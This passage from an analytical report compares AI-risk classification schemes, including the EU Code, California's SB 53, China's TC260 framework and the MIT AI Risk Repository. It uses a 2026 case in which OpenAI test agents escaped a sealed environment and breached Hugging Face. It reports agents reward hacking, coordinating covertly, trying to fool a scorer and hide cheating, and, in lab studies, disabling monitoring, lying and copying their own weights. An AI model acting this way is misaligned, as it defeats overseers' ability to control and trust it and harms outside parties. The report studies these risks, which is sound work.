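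The Code requires providers to look for risks that its drafters didn't name, which is a reasonable answer to the problem of the large "other" category in the 2021 survey. But a company may not look very hard for a risk that would delay its own product.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters "seesawed" over which risks to include, and early drafts named violations of fundamental rights among the identified risks. In the final version, a provider still has to consider fundamental rights when it compiles its wider list of risks, but violations of them are not among the four risks it must assess every time.

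The Code defines loss of control by whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its possible causes include deception, power-seeking and self-improvement, all familiar from research on misalignment. The experts who led the drafting included Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch politician who had chaired a discussion at Bletchley. The four risks also resemble developers' own thresholds, partly because the law influenced the companies. OpenAI, for example, took up manipulation again in the framework it wrote to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements.

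The Code is voluntary. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs describe it as a tool that companies can use to comply with the AI Act, whose duties are binding. The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, not to everyone who builds a product with one, so it is a poor fit for the Production Web, in which the harm comes from many companies' systems trading with one another.

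### California's two tests

None of these documents sets a number of deaths at which harm becomes catastrophic. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, does. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster that meets two conditions:

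1. A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.
2. In that incident, the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

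The wording in the California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 requires both the casualties and the conduct, but some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, list them as alternatives.

A model that helps a cult make nerve gas would meet the definition if one attack could kill 60 people. The flash crash of 2010, which Critch and Russell counted as societal-scale harm, would not, because the trading programs did none of the three things the definition lists. Gradual disempowerment fails the first test because it has no single incident. The Act also excludes information that people could easily get elsewhere and lawful activity by the federal government, which covers much of what an American military AI might do.

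Murder is a strange test to apply to software because it differs from lesser crimes largely in the killer's state of mind, and the Act doesn't explain how to determine that for a model. If an AI running a hospital's equipment killed 60 patients through incompetence, a lawyer could argue that a person who did the same would not be a murderer. Google DeepMind faced a similar difficulty in its 2025 paper, where it had to decide when an AI "knows" that it is doing harm.

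The Act's first test covers both extinction and 51 serious injuries, without distinguishing between them. Extinction was mentioned explicitly in the debate over an earlier bill, SB 1047, when the California State Assembly committee that analysed it quoted a warning about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. According to another Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 then set the threshold at more than 100 people, before legislators lowered it to 50.

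That is very low by the standards of earlier writers.

| Definition | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala, catastrophe short of world domination | 10 million or more | No figure |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophe | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |
| Shevlane and colleagues, extreme harm | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
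| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion |

Sotala's figure is 200,000 times California's. The low number makes some sense in a law, because a court can decide whether a risk of 50 deaths was foreseeable but would struggle to do so for human extinction. The Act's duties are also fairly light, so it doesn't matter much if they apply to some moderate dangers too. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the Act as a transparency law that requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

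The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also reports a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, which in the final text determines who has the heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act, while still a bill, had a narrower standard. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

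The three kinds of conduct in SB 53 resemble both the developers' thresholds and two categories in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 overview, malicious use and rogue AIs. The center's political arm co-sponsored the earlier bill, SB 1047, but that doesn't show that SB 53's wording came from the overview.

### China's framework

China developed its classification separately. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024. According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), the framework has two main categories: *inherent* risks, which come from the technology itself, and *application* risks, which come from using it. Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds *derivative* risks, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes as the broader effects of AI applications on society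 and the environment.

TC260's main categories depend on where a risk arises, regardless of intent. A terrorist who gets a weapon recipe from a model and a bank that misapplies a model could both belong under application risks. The division between inherent risks and the rest slightly resembles Yampolskiy's division between internal and external causes, though there is no sign that TC260 took it from him. Derivative risks are close to what the international report calls systemic risks.

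Other terms are harder to match. China Daily quotes a passage in version 2.0 about extremists who might use AI to design and make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework calls this a loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities. A Western list would put the case under misuse, because the loss of control is over the knowledge, and the AI may be doing exactly what its users ask.

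Version 1.0 of TC260's framework also described AI that might escape control by gathering resources, copying itself and trying to take power from people. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists "AI self-awareness" among the risks in version 2.0 and kill switches among the proposed safeguards. The "situational awareness" that Bengio and colleagues discuss is a narrower concept that does not depend on whether the system is conscious.

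In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpret version 2.0 as reflecting growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They describe it as a roadmap for standards, so its effect depends on the technical rules that follow. Chinese and international efforts to classify AI risk aren't completely separate. Singer was in the writing group for the 2026 international report, and two researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing were among its senior advisers.

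### The twelve early routes in official lists

The next table compares the twelve early routes with the British, international, European and Californian categories.

| Early route | Official category? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast takeover by one system | Yes | Loss of control, though no list requires a fast takeover or a single system |
| 2. Power shared among several AIs | No | The British paper cites Critch's story under loss of control |
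| 3. Malevolent design | No | A possible cause of loss of control in the British and international documents |
| 4. Misuse | Yes | All four, although Europe and California name particular kinds |
| 5. Design error | Yes, in the international report | Malfunctions; a cross-cutting factor in the British paper |
| 6. Hardware or environmental accident | No | Absent |
| 7. Self-modification | No | Self-improvement is a source of loss of control in the EU's Code |
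| 8. Brain emulation | No | Absent |
| 9. AI-driven war | No | Absent as a category |
| 10. Voluntary handover of power | Yes, in the British paper | Half of loss of control |
| 11. Economic displacement | Only as societal or systemic risk | Labour markets, in the British and international documents |
| 12. A permanently bad but survivable future | No | Absent, though the British paper says loss of control could be permanent |

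War is the most surprising omission, because respondents to the 2021 survey thought it about as likely as the other scenarios. It is missing partly because these documents mostly concern general-purpose models that companies develop. Governments may also be reluctant to list their own armed forces as a source of catastrophic risk.

### The dispute over loss of control

Experts disagreed about how seriously to take loss of control. The British paper reports the main objections: many experts thought it very unlikely, some thought that talk of the end of humanity distracted people from harms already happening, and some doubted that anybody could judge how plausible such hypothetical scenarios were. The annex adds that many of those who predicted human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it.

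At Bletchley, critics also used the word "existential". In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), the summary of Schaake's session describes the societal risks of known AI systems as "an existential threat to democracy", applying the word to an institution instead of a species.

The case for inclusion relies on what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act early may choose ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to irreversible damage. Some precautions are also worth taking even if the danger is remote. The roundtable on loss of control recommended testing models in secure environments and identifying decisions that nobody should hand to an AI.

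Laboratory evidence has made the scenario somewhat less hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, when told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another experiment, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. The behaviour was usually crude and appeared in situations researchers had set up. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control.

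They relied on evidence from before December 2025. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment, makes that conclusion look less secure, though the attack was far from a permanent loss of control.

The lists give some support to the complaint that a focus on catastrophe distracts from present harms. Bias and privacy disappeared from the international report, and fundamental rights lost their place among Europe's specified risks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophe instead of more immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. Loss of control remained in all three. But a shorter list doesn't prove that governments neglect what it omits. The UN panel considers some of these subjects, and European companies still have to consider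 rights. Critics would need evidence beyond these documents that money or attention moved away from present harms.

By late 2026, supporters of listing loss of control as an AI risk had largely won the argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026), published in July, makes loss-of-control assessment one of five topics in its chapter on measuring risk. Measurement is now the harder problem. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers still lack detailed threat models, and that it's difficult to decide how likely a model must be to undermine control before safeguards become mandatory.

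Governments also use the phrase for different things. In California, a model has to evade someone's control, while in the British paper people can lose control simply by continuing to give it away. A regulator who adopted the British meaning would have to track how many decisions companies and ministries were delegating to AI, which a test of the model can't reveal.

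## Sorting the same event by intent, actor, mechanism and outcome

A police force, a regulator and a research laboratory could each have good reason to classify the same AI accident differently. Most schemes of the 2020s sort by one or two of four properties: whether anyone meant harm, who was responsible, how the failure worked, and what damage it did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The attack is a useful real case for comparing the schemes because investigators have described it in unusual detail, and the main schemes all predate it, so nobody designed them to fit it.

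### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and data that AI developers share. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well its models could break into computer systems. According to OpenAI, the models ran in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off, so the results would reflect their full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

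Some of the exercises may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but they had found a way to leave each other messages. On 8 July some of them reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained login details, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

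Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had a general method for getting the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated. They most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigation covered almost nothing outside 7–13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

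The attack was serious but not catastrophic. OpenAI had shut down the research model by the end of July, and its report describes stolen data and misused accounts but no deaths or physical damage. California's list of conduct includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but the reported harm is below the threshold in the state's law.

### What each axis is good for

| Axis | A scheme that relies on it | Best suited to | What it tends to hide |
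|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Google DeepMind's four areas | Criminal law and security services | Negligence |
| Actor | Critch and Russell's tree | Courts and regulators that assign responsibility | How the failure worked, and who else contributed |
| Mechanism | DeepMind's 2022 grid | Engineers and researchers | Who is to blame, and how bad the harm is |
| Outcome | The first of California's two tests | Emergency planners | The cause, and so how to prevent a repeat |

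In the Hugging Face case, the facts for each axis came out at different times, starting with the outcome. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. Emergency planners are usually in this position. A hospital that loses its computers has to move patients to safety before anyone knows whether a criminal, a foreign government or a runaway test caused the failure. But OpenAI could not have worked out what to change from a list of the damage at Hugging Face.

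The actor's identity became public five days later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* now names OpenAI as the alleged developer and deployer, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face as the parties harmed. That is roughly what a court or an insurer would want to know first, but it leaves out several people who contributed unintentionally. The agents got out through a flaw in another company's software that its makers didn't know about, and they used login details that Hugging Face's customers had left in public view. ExploitGym's designers had said that a fraction of the exercises might be impossible. OpenAI is the obvious actor to record because it chose to run the test and was responsible for containing it, but a scheme that records only one actor omits these other contributors.

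The mechanism took longest to establish. On 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI attributed much of the agents' behaviour to *reward hacking*, which falls under specification gaming in DeepMind's 2022 grid. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training rewarded it. OpenAI found that such cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the research model. This explanation suggests specific remedies, such as removing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding stolen answers. However, sorting by mechanism alone puts the attack in the same category as the 2023 overview's boat-racing program, which harmed nobody.

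Intent is the least settled of the four. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent matters to a prosecutor, who needs a person with a guilty state of mind, and to a security service, which wants to know whether an enemy will try again. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) files his posts about the case under "accidental-cyberattacks". The label is fair to OpenAI, but it describes the agents poorly, since they worked on the attack for days. Sorting by intent also reveals little about carelessness, because a company that ignores a warning usually doesn't want the disaster that follows.

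### The MIT AI Risk Repository

With so many schemes in use, a group of researchers, mostly at MIT and the University of Queensland, collected them in a database. *The AI risk repository* describes the database, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. A search in 2024 found 17,288 articles and reports, and software that learned from the researchers' choices ranked the most promising ones first. The researchers checked 7,945 titles and abstracts, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Suggestions from experts and the public added 31 more by the end of 2025. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) calls the enlarged database version 4, which was still the newest version listed on the project's website in August 2026.

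Only five of the database's 74 documents date from 2020 or earlier, so it mainly represents the 2020s. The inclusion rules made this more likely. A document had to be in English and propose a general classification of AI risks. The rules also excluded book chapters, such as Sotala's from 2018.

The researchers then needed categories for all 1,725 risks, so they took an existing scheme, tried to sort a sample of risks with it, and changed it wherever the risks didn't fit. They called this a "best fit" synthesis. For causes, they started from Yampolskiy's grid and split its single list of causes into two questions, one about whether the cause was inside or outside the system and one about whether it was intentional. The grid then changed in three rounds:

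1. The coders found "cause" too broad and replaced it with "actor", which could be an AI, a human or something else. They noticed that they chose "environment" only when a risk had no actor, so they moved it from the question about intent to the one about actors.
2. To simplify the scheme, they cut each question to two main answers and "other". Yampolskiy's environment column disappeared into "other", along with everything ambiguous.
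3. A reviewer pointed out that people use guns to kill, but guns are not actors. "Actor" therefore became "entity".

The final causal taxonomy has three fields: entity, intent and timing. A cosmic ray that flips a bit, which had its own place in Yampolskiy's grid, now goes under "other". The researchers first translated Yampolskiy's "independently" column as unintentional, but in the final version an AI can cause harm intentionally. They count a harm as intentional if it is the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whoever has the goal.

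To classify the kinds of harm, they began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which had six areas, including misinformation and malicious uses. Many risks did not fit it, mostly failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and failures of competition and governance. The resulting *domain taxonomy* has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

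### What the published frameworks cover

The researchers could sort 1,480 of the risks by cause. The rest were too vague or weren't really risks.

| Field | First answer | Second answer | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI system, 42% | Human, 38% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional, 35% | Unintentional, 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment, 13% | After deployment, 62% | 25% |

Writers cover the risks unevenly, despite the near ties for entity and intent. The two most common combinations are people deliberately causing harm with a deployed system (18% of the risks) and deployed systems causing harm unintentionally (14%). Of the nine combinations that involve an unreleased system, only three reach 2%, and the largest is 3%. *The AI risk repository* reports that the average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains and the most comprehensive one covers 20. Failures among several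 AI systems appear in 7% of the frameworks, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%.

The shares are based on counts of entries in published lists, so a writer who divides fraud into ten varieties adds ten risks to the human column. They don't show how likely or severe any of these risks is. Most lists probably contain more about deployed systems than unreleased ones because outsiders can observe deployed systems, not because the writers compared the two and found unreleased systems safer.

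The figures for intent need care because they mix the aims of people with the aims of machines. Among the risks in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones, the coders marked 52% as intentional and 14% as unintentional. A search of the database for intentional harm would therefore return scheming AI systems as well as terrorists. The literature is also divided about why power might become concentrated in a few hands. The coders marked 35% of those risks as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as unclear.

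People may also use the two taxonomies inconsistently. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed the difficult ones with colleagues, and the researchers have not yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

### The attack under six schemes

| Scheme | Most likely place | Reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2015 | By mistake, before deployment | Independently |
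| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Outside the tree | By analogy, Type 1b, 1c or 1d |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Type 2, bigger than expected | Type 4, or outside the tree |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Rogue AIs and organizational risks | AI race as well |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misalignment | Mistakes |
| *The AI risk repository*, 2026 | AI, intentional, before deployment; AI pursuing its own goals | Human, unintentional; multi-agent risks |

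In Yampolskiy's grid, "by mistake" seems the best fit because OpenAI had accidentally rewarded cheating during training. The "independently" column fits less well because these agents did not rewrite their own code. But the message board turned many separate test runs into a group, and Yampolskiy put dangerous groups in that column too. The timing is also debatable because Yampolskiy never defined deployment. The repository's researchers take it to mean use by customers, so an internal test comes before it, but Hugging Face might reasonably consider a model inside its servers to be deployed.

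Critch and Krueger's 2020 tree covers only AI that humanity cannot stop, and OpenAI stopped this one. The tree's questions still give an interesting result when applied to an AI that can break out of its test environment. One company was responsible, so the case isn't Type 1a. If OpenAI underestimated what its agents could do, it is Type 1b. If OpenAI knew their ability but not their tendency to misbehave, it is Type 1c. It is Type 1d, involuntary deployment, only if OpenAI recognized both the ability and the tendency, although that type sounds most like an escape.

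Critch and Russell's 2023 tree covers only harm to a whole society, and an attack on one company may not qualify. If it does, it fits most naturally under Type 2, "bigger than expected", because OpenAI did not expect a research model that it kept to itself to affect anybody outside. Type 4, "willful indifference", would require OpenAI's leaders to have expected a substantial risk to society. The AI Incident Database includes a New York Times report that, months earlier, two employees had warned top executives about security and been ignored. Critics could cite this as evidence for Type 4. But a general warning about security doesn't show that the leaders expected this kind of attack, and the closed environment, though inadequate, suggests that the company wasn't indifferent.

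The earlier warnings are better evidence of an organizational failure, which is one of the four sources in the 2023 overview. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the tests, and those on duty advised that the tests didn't need to stop. In early July, agents overloaded the software that carried their messages, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it. The company removed that access, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

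Rogue AI also fits the attack, since the agents gamed a measure and tried to deceive the scorer, and the overview allows a case to have several sources. An AI race is harder to establish. Competition might explain why the company resumed testing so quickly, but the company doesn't say so in its report, and it might instead have wanted to learn about its model's dangers sooner. Malicious use is the only source there is no good reason to include.

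Under Google DeepMind's rule, the attack's category depends on whether the agents knew they were doing harm. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", which would make the attack a mistake. The later investigation makes this hard to accept, because agents discussed how to cheat and how to hide it, and Google DeepMind's definition of knowing includes reasons that an AI can't express. OpenAI also calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Although hundreds of agents were involved, the attack isn't a structural risk, because OpenAI could have prevented it on its own.

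The repository's scheme gives perhaps the strangest result, because the break-in can correctly be classified as either intentional or unintentional. It is intentional if the AI is the entity, because the agents expected it and it served their goal, and unintentional if the entity is OpenAI, which describes its models' actions as unintended. The first reading puts the case among intentional acts by AI systems before deployment, a combination that accounts for less than 2% of the risks in the database. One attack doesn't show that such events will be common, but it does suggest that the published frameworks covered too little of what a model might do while its makers are testing it.

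### An AI-assisted pandemic

The Hugging Face attack is hard to classify partly because no person wanted it. Suppose instead that a terrorist uses a chatbot's advice to make a virus, releases it and kills millions of people. Most of the schemes agree on how to classify this case. Yampolskiy's grid puts it under "on purpose, after deployment", the 2023 overview under malicious use, and Google DeepMind's scheme under misuse. In the repository it is a human, intentional, post-deployment risk in the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Other writers usually describe such dangers the same way, as the coders attributed 76% of the risks in that subdomain to humans and marked 85% as intentional.

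Critch and his co-authors are the exceptions. The 2020 report leaves the case out because the virus, rather than the AI, is unstoppable, and the 2023 tree classifies it by what the chatbot's makers expected. These disagreements are about what a scheme should cover, so more facts about the terrorist would not resolve them.

Now suppose scientists use AI to design the virus for research, and it leaks from their laboratory. Intent changes from malicious to accidental, and the main actor changes from a terrorist to a research institute. The 2023 overview would move the case from malicious use to organizational risks. But the virus spreads the same way, and hospitals need the same tests, beds and vaccines. This is the best argument for sorting by outcome when preparing for an emergency.

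Sorting by outcome is a poor way to decide what to do about AI, however. Investigators might catch the terrorist and still not know whether the chatbot made any difference, since he might have managed with textbooks. At Hugging Face, by contrast, there was no doubt that AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that wanted to restrict chatbots after the pandemic would need evidence about the mechanism, which an outcome category can't provide.

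### Does it help to combine the axes?

Combining axes solves one problem with single headings, which force people to choose between true statements about an event. OpenAI did not want the attack, OpenAI was responsible for the test, training had rewarded cheating, and Hugging Face lost private data. A record with separate fields for intent, actor, mechanism and outcome can include all four facts, and a lawyer and an engineer can each look up the part they need.

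The number of possible cells grows quickly as fields are added. The repository's three causal fields have three answers each, which makes 27 combinations. Crossing those with the 24 subdomains makes 648, many of which would be empty or absurd. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* applies seven fields (intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order) to six risks. Even two answers per field would allow 128 combinations. There are too many cells to write a separate policy for each, and doing so would serve little purpose.

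Extra fields also don't settle how to classify an event. A reader could reasonably attribute the Hugging Face attack to an AI that acted intentionally, humans who acted unintentionally, or a mixture of the two. In each case, the timing could be "before deployment" or "other", since one of the two models was a version of a commercial product. The attack therefore has six defensible classifications, even though investigators have studied it closely.

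The same classifier can label one event in different ways. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically labels AI incidents from news reports. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), attributes the attack to malfunction and unauthorized use. Another, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), attributes it to misuse and malfunction, and gives the wrong date. The labels don't represent the OECD's official views, but a careful person could have chosen either set.

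The axes therefore work better as separate search fields than as a grid to fill in. MIT researchers have used them this way for policy as well as for risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how they labelled more than 1,000 governance documents by categories including risk, actor, industry and stage of development. Someone who wants to know which rules apply to unreleased models can search by stage alone.

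To describe the Hugging Face attack well, the repository's causal taxonomy would need to record intent separately for each party, so that it could show both the agents' plan and OpenAI's lack of one. It would also need a field for severity, which its researchers left out and one of their reviewers asked for. Without that field, an AI that its developer shut down within weeks gets the same code as one that nobody could shut down.

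## Early routes that were dropped, absorbed or restored

Most schemes had a plausible place for the attack on Hugging Face, but some of the early routes no longer have one. The table tracks the twelve routes from the early catalogues through Critch and Krueger's 2020 report and into later frameworks. Only two disappeared, but several others are now part of a broader category, where they are easy to overlook.

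| Early route | In 2020 | In later frameworks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast takeover by one system | Split among several types | Misalignment, rogue AIs or loss of control | Kept, though it need not be fast or involve a single system |
| 2. Power shared among several AIs | Type 1a | Structural and multi-agent risks | Kept and promoted |
| 3. Malevolent design | Type 1e | Misuse, or a possible cause of loss of control | Merged |
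| 4. Misuse | Left out, unless the AI itself is unstoppable | Misuse or malicious use | Restored |
| 5. Design error | Type 1c | Mostly misalignment | Merged |
| 6. Hardware or environmental accident | Type 1c, with no mention of its own | None | Dropped |
| 7. Self-modification | Mostly Types 1b and 1c | Misalignment, and automated AI research | Merged |
| 8. Brain emulation | None | None | Dropped |
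| 9. AI-driven war | None | AI race, or autonomous weapons under misuse | Merged |
| 10. Voluntary handover of power | Partly Types 1a, 2b and 2c | Structural risk, loss of control or gradual disempowerment | Kept and promoted |
| 11. Economic displacement | Type 2b, a contributing condition | AI race, or systemic risks | Demoted, then partly restored |
| 12. A permanently bad but survivable future | Left out | Value lock-in and concentration of power | Restored |

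A framework may have dropped an early route because it came to look implausible or fell outside the framework's definition of catastrophe. It may also have done so because nobody could find a suitable test or remedy, or because AI developed differently from what the early writers expected. Authors seldom explain what they leave out, so outsiders often have to infer the reason.

### Copied brains and flipped bits

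Brain emulation is the clearest case of a route that technology did not follow. In 2015, Yampolskiy thought someone might build an AI by uploading the brain of an "unvetted" person. He expected similar problems from people who used computer parts to make themselves more intelligent, because their flaws would grow too. Turchin and Denkenberger thought uploading might produce human-level AI while superhuman AI was still out of reach. They also warned that the copies might differ slightly from the originals in their experiences, values or behaviour.

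Developers built capable AI by training large neural networks rather than by uploading brains, so Google DeepMind's 2025 plan sets uploaded brains aside. This omission is reasonable for one company's plan, but it doesn't show that the route is impossible.

Part of Yampolskiy's worry still applies to language models. Yampolskiy noted that IBM's Watson had learned to swear from bad data, and that an AI with bad examples could turn out like "a human raised by wolves". Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can pick up human vices without anyone copying a brain.

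Accidents from hardware or the physical environment probably disappeared partly because they seemed so unlikely. Yampolskiy thought it very unlikely that a cosmic ray would flip the one bit that kept an AI friendly, though he wanted researchers to consider the possibility. An alien signal that contains a complete AI is at least as unlikely. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) explicitly limits its scheme to classes of risk that have already occurred, so its grid has the same two timings as Yampolskiy's but only two causes, "on purpose" and "by mistake".

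Changes in technology may have contributed here too. Yampolskiy imagined a system with a single flag for friendliness, but a neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of weights, and changing one usually makes little difference. Training can be more fragile, as when OpenAI accidentally reversed a reward. That was a human error, however, and Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under organizational risks.

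### Turchin and Denkenberger's exotic entries

Turchin and Denkenberger singled out three scenarios as new or underexplored: bioterrorists who use narrow AI, a "young" AI that fights for its survival, and a mature AI that halts. AI-assisted bioterrorism is now a standard entry in lists of AI risks. Developers also study some of the behaviors expected of the young AI, such as escaping onto outside computers and gathering resources. None of the main frameworks has a category for halting.

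An AI that ruled the world could halt because of a bug, perhaps while restarting with a new version of its own code, or because it had finished its task. It might also encounter a *philosophical landmine*, an idea that makes an AI stop or become dangerous. For example, it might conclude that no observed fact can justify any goal, including its own. If it halted, all the systems it controlled would stop working, except that its military drones might keep operating unsupervised and start wars.

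Turchin and Denkenberger support this scenario with Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, from which they conclude that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt. Turing's result rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program. Engineers can often show that a particular program will keep running, and they can restart one that stops. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves call late halting a low-probability event, and it would happen only after an AI had taken over the world. Anyone who already counts the takeover as a catastrophe has little reason to plan for the AI's later breakdown.

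Some other entries depend on unsettled philosophical questions. Turchin and Denkenberger thought a world of uploaded minds that feel nothing was unlikely, because many writers consider such minds impossible. They also described a conflict between two benevolent AIs, one that cares only about humans and one that cares about all living beings. People might do well under either AI alone but suffer in a war between them.

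Some of the strange entries were plausible. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined AI-powered entertainment so addictive that people withdrew from normal life, had fewer children and died younger. They considered Facebook's news feed a mild early example. *The AI risk repository* now lists emotional dependence on AI under "overreliance and unsafe use". Turchin and Denkenberger also described ransomware that uses its takings to pay people to spread and improve it, which resembles the self-proliferation that developers worry about today.

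They wrote that researchers neglect some risks because those risks are less "fashionable" than others, and some because of conflict between groups of researchers. This explanation is hard to test, but it is a useful warning against assuming that every omission had a good reason.

### Malevolent design becomes misuse

Most frameworks treat malevolent design as a kind of misuse, although someone who misuses an AI usually takes a system that others built for another purpose, while a malevolent designer builds the harm in from the start. Yampolskiy also included saboteurs in honest projects, such as a programmer, tester or even janitor who tampers with a system before its release. He expected criminals to build AI that would commit crimes for them and shield them from legal responsibility.

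Presumably the merger suits a developer's safety plan because a company can restrict its users but is unlikely to write rules against its own bad intentions. Yampolskiy thought people could do very little to prevent malevolent AI until building it became a crime. He also recognized that it would be hard to tell a malevolent AI from a slightly more effective weapon.

Merging the categories can also obscure how much harm someone intends. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that Critch and Russell's tree doesn't explicitly consider *omnicide*, the killing of all human beings. A cult that builds an AI to end the world and a gang that builds one to bring down a country's banks would both belong under "criminal weaponization", although a government would presumably want to deal with the cult first.

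### Self-modification splits in two

Yampolskiy expected an advanced self-improving AI to check its beliefs against the world and remove any friendliness its makers had added, treating it as a bias. Frameworks now mostly treat the danger that an AI's goals will change as part of misalignment, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts self-improvement under misalignment too. The danger that AI will improve too quickly for people to keep up became a capability threshold, under names such as "AI self-improvement" and "automated research".

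Early accounts of AI self-improvement described one program rewriting its own code. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined a "father AI" that builds and tests a "child AI", then has to fight it because the child resists deletion. Today, people still train each new model, but AI systems do a growing share of the work. Companies can measure that share, which probably helps to explain why automated research is so prominent in developers' policies. It is much harder to test whether a system's goals would survive future changes.

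Google's 2026 framework combines misalignment with AI research to cover the case in which a misaligned model helps to build its successor. Self-modification is therefore one of the few absorbed routes that a later framework has partly put back together.

### Displacement and enfeeblement

People still believed in economic displacement, but Critch and Krueger demoted it to a contributing condition because they counted only extinction. They thought displacement would threaten extinction only if machines could run the economy without people. They trace the argument that such an economy could become unstoppable to a 1951 essay by Turing.

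Writers with wider definitions have given job displacement more prominence, though they place it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the automated economy as part of the AI race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives mass unemployment its own heading among the systemic risks that accumulate. Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of paid work as a main step towards gradual disempowerment.

The classification of enfeeblement has changed even more. The early lists had no separate entry for it, and the closest route was the voluntary handover of power. Critch and Krueger treated enfeeblement as a contributing condition in 2020. Hendrycks and Mazeika made it one of their eight hazards in 2022, comparing the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which people depend completely on machines. In the 2023 overview, it was only part of the section on the AI race. *The AI risk repository* codes loss of human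 agency as a risk in the 2022 paper but not in the 2023 overview.

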